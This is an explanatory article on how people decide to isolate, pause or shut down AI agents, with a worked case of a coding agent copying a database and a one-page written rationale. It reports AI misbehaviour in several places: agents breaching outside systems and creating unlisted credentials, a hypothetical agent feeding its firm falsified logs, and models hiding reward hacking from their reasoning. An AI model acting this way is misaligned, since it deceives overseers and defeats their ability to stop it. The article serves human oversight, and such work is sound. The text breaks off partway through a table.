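# Isolating or shutting down an AI system: how written reasons can support the human decision

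## What it means to isolate or switch off an AI system

Stopping an AI system means cutting it off from the networks and tools it uses, pausing it, or ending the programs that run it. Operators do all of these routinely, for maintenance or to save money. The decision becomes hard when a system has behaved in a way that may be dangerous and the people responsible have incomplete evidence and only minutes to act. In 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also raised the idea of mandatory kill switches that September.

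### The parts of a running AI system

Most systems that raise this question are *agents*, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little step-by-step supervision. An agent has several parts, often on different computers.

The model is a very large file of numbers, its *weights*, which the developer sets by training. The file does nothing until an *inference engine* loads the weights into a server's chips and computes an output for each input. *AgenTEE* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that run on local devices, distinguishes the weights, which encode the model's abilities and behaviour, from the temporary state that builds up in the engine during a computation. Cutting the server's power erases the temporary state but leaves the weights unchanged on every disk that holds a copy.

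An AI agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, the *harness*. A model alone takes in text and returns text, and it retains nothing between requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the harness as the infrastructure that turns such a model into an agent able to pursue a goal over many steps. The harness runs in a loop. It sends the model the task and the record so far, and the model returns text, which may include a request to run a command or open a web page. The harness executes the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. Because the harness holds the agent's memory and its means of acting, an operator can stop the agent by halting the harness, even while the same server keeps answering other customers with the same weights. According to the guide, the harness enforces limits on where code may run but does not evaluate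 the model's reasoning. It will therefore execute a harmful step that falls within those limits.

*Tools* are the programs and services that the harness can call, such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. Many of them require *credentials*, which are keys, passwords and tokens that prove to another service that a request is authorised. A credential usually remains valid after the program that used it stops, until it expires or someone revokes it.

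How these parts fit together affects what a stop achieves. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older arrangement in which the agent, the code it ran and the credentials were all in one *container*, a closed compartment on a server. Losing the container ended the run. Anthropic's newer service, Managed Agents, separates the harness from the *sandbox*, the confined space where the agent's code runs, and keeps the credentials out of the sandbox. A log of every model call, tool call and result connects the two, and the service can rebuild a whole run from it. This design is better engineering and protects the credentials, but destroying the sandbox no longer necessarily ends the run. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains that the sandbox may even be on the customer's own machines while Anthropic operates the rest, so an ordinary agent can be split between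 two companies.

An AI system may also exist in many copies. One set of weights can drive many agents at once, and some developers license their weights to other firms or publish them for anyone to download. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could host a copy are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have trained the model.

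For these reasons, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* concludes that there is no single plug to pull. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Hall that the difficulty depends on scale. A local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, though this assumes they know which one. Doing the same worldwide is "an almost impossible thing to do".

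### Isolation, pause, shutdown and the kill switch

*Stop* is the general word for any of these measures. They differ in what they leave running and what they leave intact.

*Isolation* cuts a system off from networks, tools, credentials or data, though the system may keep running. The term is an old one in computer security. MITRE's *Isolate*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, defines it as creating logical or physical barriers that reduce an adversary's opportunities to gain further access. The entry lists 57 techniques, from filtering outgoing network traffic to locking a door. A *pause* halts the system's activity but keeps its state, so work can resume where it stopped. A *shutdown* ends the processes that run the system, in one place or everywhere. It need not delete anything, and whoever holds the weights can start the system again.

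Responders can successfully stop an AI system without destroying it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for catastrophic incidents, Gruetzemacher (2026) accepts that a system may survive in containment, as long as it cannot operate freely and responders remove the threat before they relax the containment. Otherwise, relaxing it would bring back the original danger.

A *kill switch* is a mechanism prepared in advance for stopping a system quickly in an emergency. The best-known kind is the red button on a factory machine. Its designers assume that the person pressing it may be panicked or may never have used the machine, so the button is conspicuous and needs only one push. It halts the machine as fast as possible, even if that damages the machine, because preventing injury matters more. Engineers normally wire the button so that the machine runs only while current flows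 through the closed switch. A broken wire therefore stops the machine, whereas otherwise it could disable the button without anyone noticing.

Little of this carries over to an AI agent. The worker at the press can see the hand near the blade and knows which machine to stop, and a mistaken push loses some production. Someone monitoring an agent sees an alert or a page of logs, may not know everywhere the agent is running, and may take down a service that others depend on. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that for AI the one big switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Nitzberg suggests applying the logic of the closed circuit to data-centre chips, so that each chip would work only while it kept receiving a message from the authorities, perhaps every minute. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School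 is more sceptical of any single device. Kahana describes the kill switch as "an ecosystem of actions" and says a company that has not settled its policies beforehand has no hope of using it well.

The AI kill switches now on offer are narrower than the name suggests. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji observe in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing from Georgetown University's CSET, that switches are possible at many levels, from a single chip or network address to an entire data centre, and that broader ones do more collateral damage.

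### Who can stop what

Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control over a given switch its "intervention owner", and stress that this may not be the system's developer. A *defender*, more broadly, is anyone responsible for protecting people or systems from the AI system. Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses from monitoring up to disconnecting a building from the electricity grid, and different defenders have the means to carry out each one.

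| Defender | What it can reach | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model on its own servers, customers' access to it, its own monitoring | Copies on hardware that others control |
| Customer running the agent | Its own harness or sandbox, the credentials it issued, its data | The model's servers, and credentials it does not know about |
| Cloud host or data-centre operator | Servers, network links and power at its own sites | Copies elsewhere; it may also be unwilling or hard to contact |
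| Affected third party | Its own accounts and systems, where it can block the agent | The agent itself, at its source |
| Public authority | The other parties, through orders and courts | Sites abroad; speed, where the legal powers are untested |

None of them can reach everything, and Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the gaps overlap. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased space at a data centre. The licence gives the developer no operational control, so the developer cannot switch the agent off. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and creates credentials that nobody has listed. It also feeds its own firm falsified logs, so the firm has no reason to switch it off. The white paper notes that agents in tests have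 already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

Third parties have learned that they were involved by being harmed. The Office of Rep. Lieu, a sponsor of kill-switch legislation, cites three outside companies whose systems Anthropic's Claude models entered without authorisation during security evaluations in 2026. Public authorities mostly have to act through others. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises an analysis by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, recounts that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so an order covering only foreign nationals amounted to a worldwide shutdown.

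### From an observation to a reason for stopping

When a smoke alarm sounds, somebody goes to look, decides whether the cause is burnt toast or a burning pan, and opens a window or calls the fire brigade. A sprinkler releases water when its heat-sensitive part gets hot enough, without anyone making a decision.

Software that monitors an AI system usually raises a *flag*, a signal that some behaviour needs review. A flag is not yet a finding, since it may be a *false alarm*, raised when nothing was wrong. The opposite error is a *miss*, where something was wrong but the monitor raised no flag. Misses are common. Axios reports Anthropic's own figures from a test of its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks. Across ten trials, the monitor never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. The attacks were specially designed for the test, so the results are weak evidence about everyday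 misbehaviour, but they do show that the absence of flags doesn't prove all is well.

An *interpretive rationale* is a person's written account of what an AI system's observed behaviour probably means and why that reading does or does not justify stopping the system. The phrase has no settled use in the literature. A rationale goes from an observation to a reading of it, and from that reading to a reason for action.

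Suppose a company has set an agent to tidy a test database overnight. The observation is that at 02:14 the agent created a new access key for the company's cloud account, which its instructions did not mention. The more likely interpretation is that the agent needed to reach a backup and creating a key was the quickest way. A less likely one is that it was acquiring access that would outlast the task. Given both possibilities, the reason for action is that an unexplained key could expose customer data, while revoking it and pausing the agent would lose a night's work. This justifies revoking the key and pausing the agent, but not shutting down every agent the company runs.

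Writing the steps separately shows where people disagree. Two engineers may accept the same log entry but interpret it differently, and more evidence could settle that. More logs will not help if they agree on what the entry means but disagree about how bad it would be to stop the system. Separating the steps also exposes weak points, as in the case of the falsified logs, where the first step is wrong and careful reasoning from it leads to the wrong answer.

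The last step of a rationale also has to fit the available means. Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering a shutdown would need to know: where the incident originates, which measure will halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. A rationale that ends in "switch it off" provides none of this information.

### Advice and enforcement

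A rationale is an *advisory control*, which informs or recommends but has no effect unless a human acts. An *enforced control*, like the sprinkler, takes effect by itself when its condition is met. Some arrangements lie between the two. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company overhauled its response system. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, and the staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a *default-to-stop rule*, under which people still do the stopping but must stop the agent when in doubt. OpenAI's stated goal goes further, to "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also says that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that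 judgement already knowing how the incident unfolded, and the page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, modelled on trading halts and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors, for accidents such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow. These interactions stop once the agents are disconnected. Against a system that works to undermine human control, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate, authorised escalation, because such a system adapts to each measure. On this view, human judgement and the written rationale belong in the more dangerous case, where the system also has the most to gain from misleading the people deciding.

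Written reasons help only if someone reads them in time, has the power to act on them, and faces a system that people can still stop. The first condition is hard to meet because, as Nitzberg told Hall, people may have to decide before they have all the information. The second depends partly on incentives. Vermeer expects companies to hesitate even where the switch is trivial to build, because a shutdown would lose them money and ground to competitors. The third depends on where the system is running and on its *shutdown corrigibility*, its disposition to accept a shutdown without preventing or provoking one.

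Complete failure of the third condition is usually called *loss of control*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to scenarios where one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining ...". As Gruetzemacher notes, there is no generally agreed definition. Colgan and colleagues use a broader one from RAND, which covers any failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If a technician beside an agent's only server can easily pull the cable, the agent can be out of control under RAND's definition but not under that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most decisions about stopping a system concern cases like this, where oversight has failed but people can still regain control without extreme difficulty.

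## Writing down the reasons for and against a stop

An operator with minutes to decide whether to stop an AI system can read about one page. The page should give a recommendation, the evidence for it and the ways it could be wrong, in an order that lets the reader check each step. Philosophers and safety engineers have developed ways to structure such arguments, mostly for other purposes. A hypothetical case can show what each one contributes.

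An online retailer uses a coding agent to maintain its software. At 01:40 on a Wednesday, the agent creates a new access key that can read the customer database. At 01:52 it starts copying the database to a storage account that the engineer on call does not recognise. A monitor raises an alert at 02:05. By 02:10 the agent has copied about a quarter of the data, and at that rate it will finish a little after three. But on Monday the company approved moving the same database to a new host and gave the agent the job. The approval gives the time only as "this week", names no destination account and does not mention new keys. The migration manager has not answered the phone and is presumably asleep.

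### The parts of an argument

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin studied how people argue about practical matters, where proof is rarely available. In his account, an argument has a *claim*, or conclusion, and *data*, the facts that support it. A *warrant* is the general rule that justifies the step from the data to the claim. A *qualifier*, such as "probably", shows how strongly the arguer holds the claim, and a *rebuttal* describes when the claim would fail.

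At the retailer, the claim might be that the operator should pause the agent and revoke its new key. The data are the log entries. The warrant is that an agent should not send customer data to an account that nobody at the company can identify. The qualifier is "on present evidence", and the rebuttal is "unless the account belongs to the migration".

People tend to leave out the warrant because it seems obvious, but it is often what they disagree about. A colleague may accept every log entry and still object that agents at this company create keys in most migrations. If that is true, the new key is little cause for concern, and only the unknown account supports the argument. The colleague can raise this objection in time only if the warrant is written down.

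Both steps of an interpretive rationale, from the log to a reading of it and from that reading to an action, are arguments of this form. Each needs its own warrant, and their qualifiers can differ. The writer may doubt that anything is wrong and still be confident that a pause is right, if a pause would do little harm and would prevent a leak that could do a great deal.

### The safety case in reverse

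Engineers in rail, oil and military aviation write *safety cases*. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, quotes a common definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AI researchers have adapted the idea, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the scope within which they hold.

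A case for a stop can use the same components to argue the opposite. The writer can name an objective that the system no longer meets, or show that the system has moved outside the scope of the original argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for justifying the deployment of advanced AI, sorts arguments for safety into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't steal it (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). Each kind of argument fails in a different way. For example, an inability argument fails when the system does something its developer thought it could not do, and a control argument fails when the system gets round a restriction.

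The retailer had probably never written a safety case for its coding agent. In practice, it relied on the control argument that the agent could use only credentials the company had issued. Once the agent has created its own key, for whatever purpose, that argument no longer holds. The engineer can therefore argue for a stop without proving bad intent, by showing that the company's reason for letting the agent run no longer applies. *Safety Cases* recommends a slower version of the same step, in which auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and revoke the system's certification if new evidence invalidates it.

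This approach is limited because a failed safety argument shows only that the company lacks a justification for running the system, which may still be harmless. Somebody may supply another justification, such as a message in which the migration manager told the agent to create the key. Working out at two in the morning what the company was relying on also takes time, so when the company deploys an agent, it is better to write down the conditions for letting it run.

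*Safety Cases* also proposes that independent experts write "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case, because safety arguments often leave out important threats and evaluators may not notice. Nobody can convene two teams of experts during an incident, but two engineers can divide the work, with one drafting the case for a stop while the other looks for the best reason to let the agent continue.

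### What security teams have to justify

Teams that respond to computer break-ins already write short arguments for cutting systems off. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, set out what such an argument should contain. Their benchmark would test whether AI systems can do a security team's work during a ransomware attack modelled on the one against Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company. In one task, the AI system receives new data every 30 minutes and may submit a report that opens with its conclusion and gives the proposed actions, the machines or accounts affected and a justification.

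To justify the action, the report must explain why it is right given its effects on data security, service availability and the business, assess the current situation using concrete evidence such as log records, and predict what will probably happen if nobody acts. In the sample report, the proposal is to isolate two workstations and block one server's outgoing traffic to a hostile range of addresses. The workstations are not critical, and the server can keep working with that traffic blocked. Both workstations are rapidly encrypting files and contacting machines outside the company without authorisation. If the team waits, the ransomware will likely spread to other engineering machines.

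Toulmin's scheme has no separate place for the downsides of acting or of waiting, and an operator needs both. Cai and colleagues also ask for reasons when the report recommends no action. The same rule would suit AI incidents, since a decision to let an agent run can do as much damage as a mistaken stop and usually leaves less of a record. Cai and colleagues' scoring awards up to 40 points out of 100 for reasoning and evidence, twice as many as for the choice of action, and deducts 20 points if the reasoning is unclear or unsupported.

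The form has no field for a rebuttal, however. This matters less in a ransomware attack, because once files are being encrypted, somebody almost certainly means harm. But a coding agent copies databases as part of its job, so the main uncertainty may be whether anything is wrong at all. The benchmark's separate detection task does allow "uncertain" as an answer, and it requires at least two distinct pieces of evidence for a judgement about the type of attack. Cai and colleagues have so far produced a design and have not tested whether reports in this form lead people to better decisions.

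### Rival explanations

The same log entries can fit several explanations of what an agent is doing. At least five are worth considering in the retailer's case, and each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised work | The migration team chose this night and this account | A colleague on the team confirms it, or the company's billing records list the account |
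| Ambiguous instruction | The agent took "this week" as permission to choose the time and make a key | The company owns the account, but nobody told the agent to start or to create a key |
| Bug | A wrong setting or a faulty script sent the copy to the wrong place | The destination matches an old or mistyped setting, and other runs show the same fault |
| Hijacking by an outsider | Someone planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent read | The text appears in the agent's record shortly before 01:40, or a stranger owns the account |
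| Misalignment | The agent is pursuing an aim that neither its developer nor the company gave it | There is no fault or planted text, and the agent took steps to hide the copy |

An observation helps to choose between explanations only if it is more likely under some of them than others. The new key is a poor test, because an agent might create one under any of the five. A much better test is who owns the storage account. If the company owns it, hijacking becomes unlikely and the data is probably still safe. The engineer can also confirm ownership with the cloud host in a few minutes, without relying on anything the agent has written.

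Some distinctions, such as whether an agent is misaligned or confused, take far longer to draw. *why do models task game* studied why models cheat on tasks, using realistic coding environments and focusing on DeepSeek v4 Pro. It suggests that a general propensity to "bullshit" could explain why rates of bad behaviour are correlated across tasks, but says the common cause may be something else, such as the developer's priorities. If researchers who can rerun the same task many times have not settled the cause, an engineer on call is unlikely to tell a misaligned agent from a confused one before the copy finishes.

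The engineer does not need to know which explanation is true, provided that the response deals with all the dangerous ones. Pausing the agent would be enough for a bug, but an outsider who has obtained the new key could go on reading the database while the agent is paused. Revoking the key as well covers that possibility, so listing the explanations has changed the recommendation. An explanation is worth writing down if it is reasonably likely or if it would call for a different action. Others can wait for the investigation.

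A fixed list will leave some causes out. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt a safety engineering method that looks for causes in every part of a control system: the controller and its picture of the process, the process itself, the devices that carry out commands, the sensors and the delays between them. In the retailer's case, considering the sensors adds a sixth explanation, that the monitoring is at fault. The account may look unknown only because nobody has updated the company's inventory. Considering the controller's picture adds a check on whether the engineer is reading the current copy of the approval. Barrett and colleagues developed this approach for a simple control system and have not yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents, where tracing a cause is harder.

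### Grading the evidence

Evidence is more useful if the agent could not have altered it and if it bears directly on the question. No single type of evidence meets both conditions for every question, so the page should name the source of each fact.

Logged actions are usually the best evidence of what happened. For example, the cloud host's record that someone created a key at 01:40 is strong evidence because the agent cannot write to it. A log that the agent's own harness keeps is weaker if the agent can reach the file. Neither record shows why the agent acted. Two entries from the same log share its faults, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

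*Reports from affected parties* are independent of the agent and good evidence that harm has begun, but they come late and give little information about the cause. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark, complaints such as "Shared drive is not opening" usually arrive after the technical data, and upset users sometimes describe the problem in misleading ways. In one task, an AI system loses points for relying on these complaints, because the attack has already succeeded by the time they arrive. An outside report can still be the earliest evidence when an AI agent causes damage in somebody else's systems, which the operator cannot see.

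*Classifier flags* come from software that sorts behaviour into suspicious and ordinary, and they may carry little detail. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, a company that receives an alert gets no transcript. It can look up the category of concern, though this is sometimes missing. The guide therefore tells companies to keep their own records and have someone compare the agent's actions with the intended work. A rationale should cite what that comparison found, because the flag adds little once a person has read the log behind it.

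*Written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, is the text that many models produce before they act. It is often the only direct evidence of the model's purpose. If the agent wrote "copying the database to the new host for Monday's migration", that supports the innocent explanation, but how strongly depends on how the developer trained the model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can damage this evidence. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning credit for a task without properly doing it) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the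 model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

If a model that takes no shortcut never writes about taking one, then reasoning with no mention of a shortcut multiplies the odds that the model took one by the share of shortcuts it takes silently. At the start of Google's run that share was 11.2%, so such reasoning cut the odds about ninefold. By the end the share was 36.4%, and the same kind of reasoning cut them less than threefold. An admission remained equally strong evidence, and the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. Operators should therefore take incriminating reasoning seriously and give much less weight to reasoning that looks innocent.

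The figures come from one small run and one kind of misbehaviour, so they do not give the right factor for a coding agent at a retailer. An operator will rarely know how a model's training affected its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, but other developers may not follow that policy. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant test did not yet exist.

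How much a system's reasoning reveals also depends on the kind of behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) separates implicit influences, such as a hint planted in a multiple-choice question, from explicit cases, such as cheating on a coding task. A planted hint can sway an answer without appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning is more informative in explicit cases, and copying a database is probably closer to these because it takes several planned steps.

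Further training can repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), it made a model's reasoning more candid after the model had learned to hide its shortcuts under pressure from a monitor. Rewarding longer reasoning alone did not work, since the monitor then caught only 3.9% of the shortcuts. Google DeepMind's alignment team invests heavily in reading its models' reasoning, but says in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that it is also preparing to lose that ability.

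*The model's explanation afterwards* is the weakest evidence of the five. A model retains nothing between requests, so when the engineer asks why it created the key, it works out an answer from the record much as another reader would. If an outsider planted instructions in that record, those instructions may shape the answer too. A misaligned agent would also have reason to give a reassuring answer. The explanation is still useful for leads. For example, if the agent names a message from the migration manager, the engineer can look for it.

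### A one-page rationale for the coding agent

At 02:12 the engineer on call could send the duty manager the following page.

> *Recommendation.* Revoke the key that the coding agent created at 01:40, and pause the agent, now. Leave the shop and all other agents running.
>
> *What happened.* At 01:40 the agent created a key that can read the customer database. Since 01:52 it has been copying the database to a storage account that is not in the company's inventory. About a quarter has been copied. These facts come from the cloud host's log, which the agent cannot edit. The monitor flagged the same events at 02:05.
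>
> *Most likely explanation.* The agent is probably doing the migration approved on Monday and made the key for that purpose. Its written reasoning mentions the migration, but that is weak support. The approval does not name the account or mention a new key.
>
> *Other explanations.* A wrong setting may have sent the copy to the wrong account. An outsider may have redirected the agent. The agent may be pursuing an aim nobody gave it. Nobody can rule these out before the copy finishes.
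>
> *Why this action.* An agent should not send customer data to an account that the company cannot identify. Revoking the key should end the copy and shut out anyone else who has the key. A pause keeps the agent's state, so the migration can resume. If the copy is legitimate, the company loses a night's work.
>
> *If nobody acts.* The copy will finish a little after 03:00. If the account belongs to a stranger, the company cannot get the data back.
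>
> *What would change this.* If the cloud host or the migration team confirms that the company owns the account and chose it for the migration, let the copy continue and review the key in the morning. If a stranger owns it, or the agent has made other keys, treat this as a break-in, revoke every credential the agent can use, and call the head of security.
>
> *Not yet checked.* The cloud host was asked at 02:09 who owns the account and has not yet answered. Nobody has checked which files the agent read before 01:40. The migration manager has not answered two calls.

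The engineer thinks the innocent explanation is the most likely one but still recommends a stop. A reader in a hurry may need those two judgements stated separately. The page describes the agent as "copying" data because that is what the log shows. Writing "exfiltrating" would have presented the worst explanation as part of what happened.

The case for letting the copy run would use the same facts. Its warrant would be that approved work should go ahead unless there is evidence against the approval. On this view, the unfamiliar account is not such evidence, because a copy to a new host necessarily goes to an account the engineer has not seen before. The argument is reasonable, and it would be stronger if the approval had named the account. Its weakness is that a finished leak cannot be undone, whereas the migration can resume if the engineer pauses the agent and turns out to be wrong.

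The page goes to the duty manager because, in this example, the duty manager can have the key revoked. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026) argue that people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the means to carry it out. An organisation that gives someone the responsibility without the means creates an illusion of human control. Even a well-argued page would create that illusion if the manager had to wake somebody else for permission to act.

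### When a tidy page hides a guess

A clear layout can make a guess look like a finding. The engineer wrote the page in a few minutes from two log entries and an incomplete approval, but its headings make it look like the result of an investigation.

Safety engineering has a well-known example of the danger. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, drawn up in 2004 and 2005. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that its voluminous documents declared the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. He called this "paper safety". People had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case ended up documenting that assumption.

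In their review of the objections to safety cases, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Someone who sets out to argue for a conclusion tends to notice the evidence that supports it. In a stop decision, the bias can favor stopping the system or leaving it running. An engineer alarmed by the flag will look for signs of a break-in, and one who dreads waking the head of security will find reasons to think the migration caused the flag.

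Recording doubts in a written rationale helps. A qualifier keeps "probably" from becoming "certainly" as the document passes from one person to the next, and a rebuttal makes the writer look for contrary evidence. But the Nimrod case shows that recording doubts is not enough. According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the contractor had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe had both labels, yet the aircraft kept flying.

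Those labels did not require anyone to act. A doubt is more useful when the writer adds how to check it and what the result would change. The engineer did this for the ownership of the account. The cloud host has already been asked about it, and either answer changes what the duty manager should do. If there is time, a second person should write the rebuttal, because a writer who has already decided can list only objections that are easy to dismiss.

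The length of the written reasons also matters. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming military safety cases "risk cases" and making them succinct, proportionate and easy to understand, with their reasoning in plain view. A page that meets this standard may still persuade people more than it should. But without one, people in most incidents would decide on the same thin evidence and leave their reasoning unwritten, so colleagues couldn't challenge it at the time and investigators couldn't examine it later.

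## Deciding how much evidence is enough

The engineer at the online retailer thought the coding agent was probably harmless but still recommended stopping it, because a small chance of losing the customer database can outweigh a large chance of losing a night's work. The chance needed to justify a stop depends on the size of the two losses. Doctors face the same question when they treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain, and they have a formula for it. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer.

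### The threshold for a stop

Let *p* be the probability that something is really wrong and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Let *B* be the net loss that a justified stop avoids, meaning the harm it prevents minus the disruption it causes. Stopping gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it pays when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

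Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. It can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because quick action can save the patient, but doctors want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

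Suppose that a justified stop would save the retailer $5 million. Isolating the agent, by revoking its new key and blocking its access to outside storage, would cost $50,000 if it proved needless. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability that the agent is harmful exceeds 50,000/5,050,000, or about 1%. A needless shutdown would cost $500,000, because it would also end the agent's other jobs, some of which keep the shop running. That raises the threshold to about 9%. An engineer who is 95% sure that the agent is harmless should therefore isolate it but not shut it down.

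Both figures come from comparing a stop with doing nothing. Choosing between the two stops takes another calculation, because isolation may already prevent most of the harm. If isolation would save $4 million of the $5 million, a shutdown saves another $1 million when the trouble is real and costs an extra $450,000 when it isn't. The engineer should then choose a shutdown over isolation only if *p* exceeds 450,000/1,450,000, or about 31%. If isolation would save the full $5 million, a shutdown costs more and saves nothing extra.

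The two inputs must also refer to the same event. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting, which happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent. The engineer could make a similar mistake by defining *p* as the chance that a stranger gets the data and then reducing *B* because the data might never reach one. That discounts the loss twice for the same uncertainty and makes a stop look less worthwhile than it is.

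### What one flag is worth

To estimate *p*, the engineer needs to know how often agents cause this kind of trouble and how reliable the monitor is. Bayes' rule combines the two and is easiest to apply to *odds*, the ratio of bad cases to harmless ones. The odds after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely a flag is in a bad case than in a harmless one.

The example takes its two rates for the monitor's reliability from an experiment in Raghav's *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (October 2026). Raghav gave an AI agent a secret, such as a password-like token, and a rule never to share it. A second agent then pressed for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, estimated whether that output would leak the secret. On test runs with the model Qwen3-32B,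 the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking outputs, or 82%. It also flagged 5.5% of outputs in runs where the agent never leaked the secret.

Such a monitor flags 82% of bad cases and 5.5% of harmless ones, so a flag is about 15 times more likely in a bad case than in a harmless one. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 cases, the monitor flags 82 of the 100 bad ones and about 5,500 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 1.5% of the flagged cases are bad. A 1.5% chance that a case is bad is enough to isolate the agent but not to shut it down.

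*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Many people find this surprising, and physicians often put the figure at 80%.

The share of flags that are correct depends as much on how rare real trouble is as on how good the detector is. In Raghav's test, 24% of the flags marked real leaks, because leaks made up about 2% of the outputs instead of one in 1,000.

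Published test results can make a detector look far more useful than it would be in real use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They also tested their own detectors, one of which ranked an attacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. But if 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would make about 0.4% of its alerts real, which would not justify even isolation.

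Another limitation is that Raghav's probe mostly detects that a disclosure is coming, whether or not it is allowed. When the agent shared the secret immediately after reading it, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of cases, both permitted and forbidden. The 5.5% rate comes from runs in which the agent kept refusing to share anything. A similar monitor at the retailer might flag nearly every database copy, including authorised ones, so a flag would be almost no help in judging whether this copy was authorised.

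### Adding a second sign

Suppose the cloud host now reports that somebody opened the receiving account that same evening, which is 20 times more likely if something is wrong than if nothing is. If this evidence is independent of the flag, the engineer multiplies the odds by 20 and gets a probability of about 23% that something is wrong.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of real trouble | Above 1%, for isolation? | Above 9%, for shutdown? |
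|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1% | No | No |
| Flag | 15 | 1.5% | Yes | No |
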